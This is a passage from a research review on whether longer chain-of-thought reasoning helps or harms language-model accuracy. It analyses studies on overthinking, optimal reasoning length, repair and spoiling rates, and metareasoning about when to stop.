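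Comparing thinking with no thinking cannot show what happens when a model that already thinks does so for longer. Scores at different effort settings, like those Gema and colleagues collected for OpenAI's models, are more useful. But in an overall score that combines many tests, gains on some could offset declines on others. For example, a model might score the same overall at its two highest settings because it gained 5 points on half of the tests and lost 5 on the rest.

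These results may not hold for newer models. All nine models in the study by Gema and colleagues came out in the first half of 2025, and developers have since had time to train models to stop sooner or ignore distractions. Testing newer models on standard arithmetic problems would not show whether they have improved in this way, because larger budgets did not make the older models less accurate on those problems.

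### Why there might be a best length

*Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that, for a variety of models and ten tasks that require logic or keeping track of changes, accuracy peaks at a certain number of reasoning tokens, which it calls the critical length. In *When More Is Less* (2025), Yuyang Wu and colleagues proposed a mathematical explanation for such a peak. In their account, breaking a problem into more steps makes each step easier but creates more opportunities for error.

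Let T be the difficulty of the task, M the capability of the model and N the number of steps. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, give the simplest version of the model, in which the chance of an error at each step is T/(NM). This alone would make more steps always better, so there must also be some risk that does not shrink as the steps get easier, such as a slip in copying a number. If that risk is σ per step and every step has to be right, then

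accuracy = [(1 − T/(NM)) × (1 − σ)]ᴺ.

When σ is small, the best number of steps is roughly

N* ≈ T / (M√(2σ)).

For example, the table compares models with capabilities of 20 and 40 on a task with a difficulty of 10 and a 1% risk of a slip at each step.

| Steps | Accuracy, weaker model | Accuracy, stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 55.1% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 55.1% | 71.6% |
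| 16 | 51.2% | 66.2% |
| 32 | 43.8% | 56.4% |

The weaker model does best with four steps and the stronger one with two. The best number of steps would be higher for a harder task, and it is lower for a more capable model because that model can manage larger steps. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about capability from a different theory. In its tests on AIME problems, no single length was best for the whole set because the problems varied in difficulty. A fixed reasoning length can therefore be too long for some problems and too short for others.

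Wu's model describes how finely to divide a task, which is different from continuing after the task is done. It also assumes that one wrong step ruins the answer and that the language model never checks its work. If a language model could catch half its mistakes, σ would be halved and the best length would grow by about 40%. One that kept its two-step answer and used further steps only to look for mistakes might not get worse at all. The peak depends on using a single unchecked chain of steps, much as minimax errors depend on how the program backs up its estimates.

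Guo and colleagues locate the problem elsewhere. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to look back at its earlier text, and they argue that as the text grows, attention spreads over more of it and the model finds it harder to retrieve the exact state of the problem. In their account, the error rate per step rises as the chain gets longer, even if each step is equally easy:

error at step d = ε₀ + γd/L,

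where ε₀ is the initial error rate, γ is the rate at which attention weakens and L is the number of steps over which it remains usable. With their values for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the error rate starts at about 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per step. The probability of m correct steps in a row is then at most about

exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1)).

The predicted accuracy is 77% for ten steps, 50% for twenty-two and 34% for thirty. With a constant error rate of 2%, it would be 55% after thirty steps. On puzzles that involve rearranging a list, GPT-4o got 78% right when the shortest solution took ten moves and 34% when it took thirty. The researchers derived the error rates from the same curve of accuracy against depth, so the close match is not independent support for the theory.

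Guo and colleagues also tested whether training or prompting a model to change how long it reasons would solve the problem. Training on solutions of the best length raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised it by 0.8. They take this as evidence of a limit in the architecture, because they would expect gains of at least 5 and more than 10 points, respectively, if models merely tended to reason for the wrong length. They acknowledge that these thresholds are their own, not predictions made by Wu and colleagues.

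A larger weakness is that the experiments mostly compare puzzles that need few moves with puzzles that need many, so the longer chains of reasoning come from harder problems. To show that longer reasoning does harm, the researchers would have to lengthen it on the same puzzle. They came closest with the prompt for longer reasoning, which helped slightly. The attention account better explains why long tasks are difficult than why extra thinking would spoil an easy one.

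Neither theory applies to the questions about fruit. Counting an apple and an orange takes about one step, so small errors cannot accumulate. Guo and colleagues limit their claim to tasks in which a model must track an exact state through many operations. The Claude models failed because they gave weight to irrelevant information, as they also did when predicting grades from sleep.

For the tasks that Guo and colleagues cover, handing the exact steps to a conventional program was a better use of computation. Models that could do this solved 76–94% of the list puzzles, compared with 17–42% for models that wrote out every step themselves.

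## Why wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning

When a language model chooses its own reasoning length, its wrong answers usually come with longer reasoning than its right ones. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek R1's reasoning on medical questions averaged 8,118 characters when the answer was wrong and 3,648 when it was right, although the reported statistics imply only about seven wrong answers. *BARREL* (2025) found the same pattern in all five models it tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and described it as overthinking. But *Stands to Reason* (2025) found no consistent relationship between length and accuracy when models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters had to detect idioms.

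Long reasoning can be a useful warning sign of an error without causing it. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* suggests trusting answers with less than about 5,000 characters of reasoning. This could be good advice even if shortening the reasoning would not improve any answer.

### Harder questions

The simplest explanation is that hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, using either 2,000 or 8,000 tokens on each. It gets 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right at either length, so length has no effect on accuracy. But because it usually writes more on the hard questions, its answers with longer reasoning are wrong more often.

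| | Short answers | Right | Long answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| Hard questions | 100 | 40 | 400 | 160 |
| All questions | 500 | 400 (80%) | 500 | 250 (50%) |

Wrong answers average about 6,290 tokens and right ones about 4,310, and the correlation between length and accuracy is −0.31. Limiting the model to 2,000 tokens would still leave accuracy at 65%, though someone who saw only the bottom row might expect 80%.

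Difficulty cannot explain all long reasoning, though. Caldarella and colleagues found that models could answer many of the questions that prompted long reasoning with little or no reasoning.

### Cut-off answers and faulty scoring

An output limit can make long answers wrong by cutting them off. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and changed only the maximum number of tokens per answer.

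| Maximum tokens | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

When output is limited to 256 tokens, the longest answers are the ones that hit the limit, and many of them count as wrong only because the model has not finished. These runs had the model's thinking mode off. With thinking mode on and the same limit, the model used all 256 tokens for reasoning, wrote no answer, and scored 8.4%.

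Answers cut off at the maximum length do not fully explain why wrong answers tend to be longer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers were longer in nearly all the models it examined, even among answers well below that limit.

Scoring can also introduce errors. A program usually has to extract the final answer from the model's text, and Verma applied three extraction rules to the same outputs. Accuracy was 90.4% with a rule that took the last number, 87.9% with one that looked for a number after a fixed marker, and 54.6% with a looser search for certain phrases and equals signs. A long answer contains more intermediate results that such a rule could extract instead of the final one, although Verma did not test whether extraction errors increase with length.

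Faulty questions and answer keys can have a similar effect. If none of the listed options is right, a careful model may keep checking its work and then lose the point, though a shorter answer would not have earned it either. Hu and colleagues describe this behaviour on questions with missing information, where models often notice the gap early but then doubt themselves and speculate at length about what the user meant.

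### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell a failure of reasoning from a limit on output. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

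The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Around that size they also began to reason less, although most were well below the 64,000-token limit. The usual correlation can therefore reverse on very hard problems, where a model may stop reasoning early and answer wrongly.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write down, so the solution for twelve disks needs about 41,000 tokens and the solution for thirteen needs about 82,000. The second figure is over the limit, so no model could write out the thirteen-disk solution, however well it reasoned.

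But most models failed before they reached nine disks, and eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of the comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. Lawsen corrected this after readers pointed out that they don't, and now argues that models stop before reaching the limit because they predict that the answer will be too long. One model did write that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answers were cut off, and the paper concluded that the limit was not the main problem, though models could still have stopped early for the reason Lawsen gives.

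Lawsen's criticism of another puzzle is stronger. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises the same objection. The impossible puzzles don't account for every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

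Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks. Nearly all the programs worked and took under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a precise figure. The models evidently knew the method. But Shojaee and colleagues had found that putting the method in the prompt didn't help models write out longer solutions. The difficulty is probably in carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake. Neither side's evidence suggests that the models would have done better by reasoning less.

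### Many attempts at one problem

Comparing several answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty. *ShorterBetter* (2025) collected ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small models trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. On problems with both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. *Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 128 answers per problem from each of two models and also found that longer answers to the same problem were less accurate.

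Some attempts at the same problem still go better than others. A model that is stuck may try one approach after another, and it would also have been wrong if it had stopped sooner. Or it may make a mistake near the start and spend thousands of tokens trying to fix it. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times, finishing after 3,000 tokens when it starts well and after 9,000 when it makes an early mistake.

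| | Attempts | Right if stopped at 3,000 tokens | Right at full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good start | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Early mistake | 40 | 4 | 12 |
| All attempts | 100 | 58 | 66 |

The long answers are right 30% of the time and the short ones 90%. Yet the extra reasoning raises overall accuracy from 58% to 66%, because it corrects some mistakes. Longer answers to a single problem can therefore be wrong more often even when the extra reasoning helps.

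Wang and colleagues think early mistakes explain their result. They took wrong answers, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each, and had the model continue. For most of the wrong answers, continuing from just the first 20% made the model much less likely to succeed than starting from scratch.

Researchers trained models to abandon a bad attempt and start again. With conventional training, wrong answers were longer than right ones, and the researchers observed that in many failed attempts, the model was trying to fix a flawed beginning. When the models could restart, right and wrong answers were about the same length, and accuracy improved. On the 2025 AIME, one model got 21.2% right, compared with 8.6% after conventional training that generated the same number of tokens.

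One example in the paper doesn't fit the explanation well. The problem is to find the values of k for which a certain line touches a circle. In the shorter answer, the model derives the equation of the line and solves for k. In the longer one, it derives the same correct equation, then works it out again with coordinates, puts k on the wrong axis and replaces the correct equation with a wrong one. Some of the correlation may therefore exist because extra reasoning causes errors.

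### Problems that a model sometimes solves

*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models on two sets of mathematics problems, then grouped the questions by how often a model solved them. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as the average right answer to that question, or slightly shorter, and lower when it was much shorter or much longer. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference.

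Part of this contrast is unavoidable. Of the GSM8K questions that Qwen3-4B solved more than 75% of the time, it solved 84% on every one of its 64 attempts, so length could not be related to accuracy on those. The method may also exaggerate the peak a little, because He and colleagues measured each length relative to the right answers to the same question. This automatically places right answers near the centre of the scale, especially when there are few of them.

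They also changed the lengths by training Qwen3-1.7B with a lower reward for longer answers. Its reasoning got shorter on questions of every difficulty. Accuracy rose on many of the questions it had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time and fell slightly on the easiest ones. This is closer to a causal test, but training changes how a model reasons as well as how much it writes. When Qwen3-4B was trained with the same reward, its answers got shorter at first and then longer again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer.

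He and colleagues then used a training procedure that compares the shorter half of the model's answers to each question with the longer half and rewards whichever length is more accurate. Qwen3-4B averaged 57.4% on four mathematics tests after this training, compared with 54.8% after training that rewarded only right answers, and it used 11% fewer tokens. The improvement does not prove that the extra length had been reducing accuracy. If long answers come from bad starts, penalizing them may also teach the model to start better.

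### Failed steps

The length of a model's reasoning may matter less than how the model uses it. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, 2025) collected 16 answers per question from ten reasoning models on 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. They subtracted each question's average before calculating correlations, to control for differences in difficulty. For most models, shorter reasoning still went with higher accuracy.

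They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw a diagram of each answer's steps and mark the attempts that the model had abandoned. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps in these abandoned attempts:

failed-step fraction = failed steps / all steps.

If 6 of an answer's 20 steps are spent on approaches that led nowhere, its fraction of failed steps is 0.3. Answers with a lower fraction tended to be more accurate in all ten models, on both mathematics and science, but shorter answers were not as consistently more accurate.

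Feng and colleagues also sampled 64 answers to each AIME 2025 problem and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. This was about 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than picking at random, and choosing the shortest answer usually gave a smaller gain. They describe this as causal evidence, but they only selected among finished answers, and the shortest answer would be a good choice even if length were just a symptom of a bad start. On a set of older competition problems, choosing the shortest answer reduced the Qwen models' accuracy to zero, perhaps because the models had seen the problems in training.

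A better test was to edit the reasoning. The researchers took 80 wrong answers from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and cut each one off just after a failed attempt. They had each model continue from this text, from the same text without the failed attempt, and from the text with a short summary in place of the failed attempt. The table shows how often the models then reached the right answer.

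| Model and failed attempt | Attempt kept | Attempt removed | Attempt summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed attempt raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. This is good evidence that reasoning a model has abandoned can still interfere with what it writes next. Replacing the attempt with a summary often preserved most of the gain, so the model could sometimes keep a record of what it had tried without the full loss of accuracy.

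But all the edited answers had ended wrong, so their failed attempts may have been unusually damaging. In an answer that ends right, an abandoned attempt may have helped by ruling out a bad approach. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether exploring and backtracking do harm on average. It does suggest that the harm comes from leaving the failed text in the model's context, which a better method could avoid.

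### Comparing answers that follow the same plan

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to separate length from the choice of approach. They sampled many answers to each question and looked for pairs that followed the same plan, with one answer at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model that couldn't see the numbers judged whether the plans matched. They tested 25 models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

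In Qwen3-4B's answers, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. The difference in accuracy almost disappeared among the same-plan pairs. Across thirteen reasoning models, excluding DeepSeek's own distilled models, the longer answer in a pair averaged 0.5 percentage points less accurate. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the plans instead, the difference was 0.7 percentage points.

The −0.252 figure is a correlation for one model and the −0.005 figure is a difference in accuracy averaged over several, so they are on different scales. Pairing also removes differences in both question difficulty and plan, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the raw correlation.

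Longer answers did better in some groups. DeepSeek's distilled models gained about 2 points on MATH-500, and Mistral 7B, a small non-reasoning model, gained 8 points on GSM8K. To find out why, Wang and Reid had a language model label the additional text without telling it which answer was right. Restating or elaborating a point made no difference to which answer was right. DeepSeek's models checked results more often when the longer answer was right and the shorter one wrong.

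But holding the plan fixed may hide the harm that overthinking causes. Suppose that longer reasoning leads a model to abandon its plan in 20% of attempts, and that this lowers its chance of being right in those attempts from 80% to 40%. Longer reasoning then lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. The same-plan pairs would show no loss, because they leave out every attempt in which the plan changed. They would also miss any benefit from abandoning a bad plan for a good one. Wang and Reid's result is therefore good evidence that writing more while following the same plan does little harm, but it does not show whether having more time to change plans is harmful.

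The researchers also rewrote a model's reasoning in a concise and a wordy version with the same content, hid the numbers, and had a model finish the answer from each. The wordy version usually helped, typically by 1 to 4 percentage points, but one model lost about 21 points with it on a task about coin flips. In a related test, padding the concise version with irrelevant text to the same length brought little or no benefit. Models don't normally work from rewritten text with the numbers hidden, so these figures may not apply to reasoning they write themselves.

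### What a causal test would need

To test whether longer reasoning causes wrong answers, an experiment has to set the length of the reasoning independently of how well the attempt is going. Experiments that assign token budgets do this, although the prompt that sets the budget may itself affect the answers. A more direct test would stop each attempt at a point chosen in advance and make several copies of the unfinished text. The model would answer immediately from some copies, chosen at random, and continue as usual from the others. Both groups would then share the same question and the same early reasoning, including any mistakes.

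The comparison would have to include every attempt, regardless of whether the model later changed its plan or ended up right. Choosing questions that models have already done badly on would also limit the result. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) intervened on length by prompting for shorter answers, but only on 115 problems selected because larger models had done worse on them than smaller ones. Its results cannot show how often brevity helps on ordinary questions.

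The researchers would also need questions with verified answers, a scoring rule that works equally well on short and long text, and an output limit that almost no answer reaches. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 78%, a simple comparison needs about 6,500 independent answers in each group. Starting both groups from copies of the same unfinished text would reduce that number, but one year's 30 AIME problems would still be far too few.

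Forcing an early answer can distort it, so the researchers would also have to ask for it in more than one way and check that the results agree.

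## Right answers abandoned partway through reasoning

Researchers test whether a language model reached a right answer and then abandoned it. They cut its finished reasoning at several points, prompt it to answer from the reasoning up to each point, and compare those answers with its final one.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes a simple test in which models had to answer after only part of their reasoning. Given the first 75% of it, they still solved over 90% of the problems they had solved with all of it. Given half, they solved about three-quarters of those problems, and given a quarter, nearly half. Cutting the reasoning also turned some wrong answers into right ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed with the cut at 75%, so the last quarter of the reasoning must have spoiled about as many right answers as it corrected wrong ones.

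### Stopping at the first right answer

Caldarella and colleagues cut the reasoning before the first line and at every line break. They tested five models that reason about images on six sets of questions about diagrams, pictures and illustrated mathematics, and two text-only models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on GPQA and AIME 2025. They call overthinking verbose if the model reaches the right answer partway through and still ends with it, and harmful if the model ends with a wrong one.

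The table gives some of their results. The last column shows what accuracy would be if every attempt stopped at its first right answer.

| Model and test | Immediate answer | Full reasoning | Stopped at first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| R1-VL, MathVerse | 26.2% | 52.8% | 68.5% |
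| VL-Rethinker, AI2D | 82.4% | 83.6% | 90.7% |

Stopping at the first right answer would raise the image models' accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average, more than the models had gained from being trained to reason. Caldarella and colleagues put the largest gain at 21%, but their tables show gains of 23.3 points for R1-VL on the MathVision test and about 33 points for both text-only models on AIME.

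These gains equal the harmful overthinking rates. An attempt that was ever right ended either right or wrong, so the last column is always the accuracy with full reasoning plus the rate of harmful overthinking. For Qwen3 on GPQA, that is 55.8% + 22.1% = 77.9%. Comparing the first two columns shows the average effect of reasoning, which was usually to improve accuracy. One exception was ThinkLite-VL on a multiple-choice test, where accuracy was 75.7% without reasoning and 75.1% with it.

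### Lucky guesses

Because stopping at the first right answer requires the answer key, the method credits a model with any lucky guess along the way. Suppose a model guesses blindly among four options at each of five points, the last of which gives its final answer. It is right at least once with probability

1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%,

but it ends right only 25% of the time. By the definition above, it overthinks harmfully on 51% of questions, and stopping at the first right answer would triple its accuracy. Yet its accuracy was 25% at every point, so the extra guesses did no harm.

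Cutting off a model's reasoning at neighbouring points usually produces similar answers, so five cuts in real reasoning are less likely to include a lucky correct answer than five independent guesses. But the researchers made far more than five cuts, because they asked Qwen3 for an answer after every step, and its reasoning on AIME problems averaged 372 steps.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that if the abandoned right answers were lucky guesses, they would be more common on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is most likely to be right. But among questions that a model got right at some point, its final answer was wrong on 11% of the multiple-choice questions and 24% of the free-form ones.

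This is a good reply to the claim that models guess blindly, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so five blind guesses would include the right one only 0.5% of the time. But a model may be switching between a few plausible answers. If it gives each of three answers a third of the time, and one of them is right, five answers include the right one 87% of the time and the last is right 33% of the time, however many answers the question allows. The two formats also use different questions. Free-form questions may be harder or prompt longer reasoning, which means more cuts. And a model that has lost the right answer to a multiple-choice question may still guess it at the end, which lowers the measured rate for that format.

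The researchers also repeated the analysis for one model on MathVision with different random seeds, prompts and answer-extraction models. The questions on which the model needed the most steps to reach a right answer were largely the same each time, which would not happen by pure chance. But this agreement could come mostly from questions the model always gets right at once and questions it never gets right, so it does not show that right answers on the other questions were more than luck.

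Right answers are better evidence when a model writes them down without being interrupted. Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles and used simulators to check every solution that appeared in their reasoning. On simple puzzles, the models often found a correct solution early and then explored incorrect ones. On somewhat harder puzzles, correct solutions mostly came late, after incorrect ones. A correct list of moves is hard to produce by luck, so models do continue past real solutions. However, they usually solved the simple puzzles in the end, so most of this was verbose overthinking.

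A stopping rule that doesn't use the answer key recovered none of the gain. Caldarella and colleagues stopped the image models once the answer had stayed the same for five steps. This roughly halved the length of the reasoning, from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after two unchanged steps lowered it to 63.2%. On average, then, the reasoning that the rule cut off would have improved accuracy.

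The researchers also report that the five-step rule raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%. This is hard to accept because it implies that the shortened reasoning contained right answers on more questions than the full reasoning did, and cutting a text short cannot add right answers to it. Accuracy plus the rate of harmful overthinking gives the share of questions on which a model was ever right, which would be 76.6% for the full reasoning and 82.7% for the shortened version.

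### How models talk themselves out of an answer

To see why answers changed, Caldarella and colleagues took 4,842 cases of harmful overthinking from the image models. They gave a judge model, Qwen3.6-35B, the complete reasoning and the part up to the last point where the answer was right. The judge classified the main error after that point as visual, logical or a miscalculation.

Miscalculations were not the most common type of error for any model on any test, and often made up less than 10% of cases. On MathVerse, logical errors accounted for more than half of the cases for four of the five models. Visual errors were more common on tests that depend on reading a picture, and reached 73.8% for ThinkLite-VL on MathVision. In one example, a model counted six missing bricks in a wall, then described a detail on the right-hand side that wasn't there and changed its answer to five. In another,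 a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, even though herring would increase according to its explanation.

The judge had to choose one of the three types even when the case was unclear, and none of the types covered an earlier answer that was right by luck. The classification therefore describes the errors in the later reasoning but cannot show how often the model had really solved the problem before it abandoned the right answer.

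Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, read 80 cases in which a model had moved from a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another method and made a mistake, and in the other 10, its reasoning became repetitive and lost focus. The researchers had lengthened the reasoning by adding "Wait", which may have encouraged the model to reconsider.

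Zhou and colleagues tested two models with 32 billion parameters, s1-32B and a version of DeepSeek R1, on 60 AIME problems with reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. They conclude that beyond about 7,000 tokens, the model lost more right answers than it gained. They count 55 gains and 60 losses from that budget onwards, and 24 gains and 79 losses from 12,000 onwards.

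These counts cannot be correct as described. Each should cover all the changes between a given budget and 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as the starting budget rises. Instead, losses grow from 31 when counted from 1,000 tokens to 83 when counted from 16,000, where the count should be zero. The counts also conflict with the accuracy figures. The 43 gains and 61 losses after 8,000 tokens would lower accuracy on 60 problems by 30 percentage points, but the reported accuracy rises from 53.8% to 54.9%. The final drop of 0.9 points is equivalent to about half a problem. The study therefore offers little reliable evidence about when longer reasoning begins to lower accuracy.

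### Counting repairs and losses

A count of abandoned answers has to be set against a count of corrected ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, does this with two rates. Let p be the share of answers that are right before some further step of computation, r the share of wrong answers that the step repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × s.

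Suppose each further block of reasoning repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. For a model that is right 70% of the time, a block repairs 6% of all answers and spoils 3.5%, so accuracy rises to 72.5%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, it repairs 2% and spoils 4.5%, so accuracy falls to 87.5%. The two effects balance when

p = r / (r + s) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%.

If the rates stay the same, accuracy moves towards 80% whether it starts above or below that level. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that each block multiplies the remaining gap to 80% by 1 − r − s, which is 0.75 here.

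| Blocks of further reasoning | Starting at 70% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 83.2% |
| 8 | 79.0% | 81.0% |

Rechecking can therefore help a weak model but harm a strong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes this point about reasoning models, which answer most questions correctly and so have few errors to repair and many right answers to lose. At 95% accuracy, the share of wrong answers repaired must be 19 times the share of right answers spoiled for rechecking to break even.

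Accuracy can fall even when the repair rate is well above the spoiling rate. In one of Reitich's experiments, the model Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after seeing another model's worked solutions. It repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones (27%), so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%.

Reitich also reanalyses a 2024 result by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 grade-school problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. Since only nine answers were wrong to begin with, GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. Even if it had corrected all nine errors, getting 5% of the 191 right answers wrong on review would have lowered its score.

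The calculation with fixed rates assumes that the chance of a change depends only on whether the current answer is right. *MarkovScale* (2026) makes the same assumption in its model of repeated revision. With one pair of rates like those in the example, accuracy can rise or fall towards the balance point, but not both. Ghosal and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as they kept adding "Wait", so the rates must change as reasoning gets longer or differ between questions.

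### Both rates from the same unfinished reasoning

Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, measured both rates by comparing a model's answers with and without further reasoning. They stopped its reasoning every 256 tokens, up to 4,096. At each stop, they had the model answer immediately and also after each of four separate 256-token continuations, with the same prompt before every answer. This is close to an ideal causal test because both groups start from the same unfinished text.

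The problems came from GSM8K and MATH-500. The table shows the results on 372 problems that the researchers had set aside for the final analysis. The last two rows follow from the others by the formulas above.

| | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired by one continuation | 26.6% | 18.9% |
| Right answers spoiled by one continuation | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Share of immediate answers that were right | 83% | 80% |
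| Accuracy at which the effects balance | 95% | 91% |
| Average change in accuracy | +3.2 points | +2.2 points |

Both models were below their balance points, so another block of reasoning helped on average. A third model, based on Llama, repaired 10.2% of wrong answers and spoiled 0.9% of right ones, which puts its balance point at about 92%. Many of the repairs probably came from completing a calculation rather than correcting a mistake, since a model that has to answer after 256 tokens may not have finished.

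Longer continuations did not appear to do more damage. In a test on 200 of the problems, doubling the block to 512 tokens raised Qwen3's repair rate from 26.6% to 36.0%, while the spoiling rate stayed at about 1.5%. The gain per token fell.

The spoiling rates may be too low for reasoning still in progress. The totals work out to 15 stopping points per attempt, so they seem to include points after the model had finished, when no further change was possible. Excluding those points would raise both rates and could move the balance point, but it would not reverse the average result, because repairs would still outnumber losses. For Qwen3, one continuation from every stopping point produces about 980 repairs and 260 losses.

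Small losses per block can add up to a high rate of abandoned answers. A right answer that faces a 1.4% risk in each of 15 blocks is lost at least once in 19% of cases, although later reasoning may recover it. Rates of harmful overthinking like those that Caldarella and colleagues report can therefore occur even when reasoning raises accuracy on average. The rate also depends on how losses are counted. Qwen3 lost 2.9% of right answers in at least one of the four continuations, twice the rate for a single continuation, because each answer had four chances to be lost.

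Chu and colleagues tested small models on mathematics at moderate lengths. Their results do not rule out a decline at much greater lengths, such as the 16,000 tokens that Ghosal and colleagues forced models to use on similar problems. The results also do not show that a model with 98% accuracy would lose accuracy by continuing, even though 98% is above every balance point here. Its few remaining errors might be harder to repair, and its right answers might be more secure. Some evidence supports the second possibility. All three models were less likely to abandon a right answer that they had also given at recent stopping points than one that had appeared only lately.

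## Deciding when to stop thinking

If further thinking uses time or computation and sometimes spoils a right answer, an agent needs a rule for when to stop. Researchers call this problem metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to do and when to end them. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the theory to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good, who had chess programs in mind, separately proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve the decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory in work published up to 1991.

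### The net value of a computation

In this theory, the net value of a computation is

expected quality of the choice after it − expected quality of the current choice − cost.

The agent carries out the computation with the highest net value. When no computation has a positive net value, it stops and acts.

Suppose a program must choose between two moves. It knows that move A is worth 50. Move B is worth either 30 or 60, with equal probability, so it averages 45 and the program would now play A. A further search would reveal B's true value. Half the time this would be 60 and the program would switch to B, and otherwise it would stay with A, so its choice would be worth

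0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55

on average. The search improves the choice by 5. If it costs 2, its net value is 3 and the program should search. If it costs 6, the program should play A at once. If B were worth either 42 or 48, the search would be worthless at any price, because the program would play A whatever it found.

In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) uses the same reasoning as Good's theorem to prove that the value of a single computation is never negative, leaving aside the resources it uses. An agent that judges its own computations correctly therefore stops only when the resources needed to continue would outweigh the benefit.

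More thinking can make decisions worse when a system always acts on its latest result. For example, a language model that always gives its latest answer should stop if another block of reasoning would spoil more answers than it fixed, even if tokens are free.

### Looking only one computation ahead

Comparing every possible sequence of computations takes too long, so many methods assume that the next computation will be the last. This makes them stop too early.

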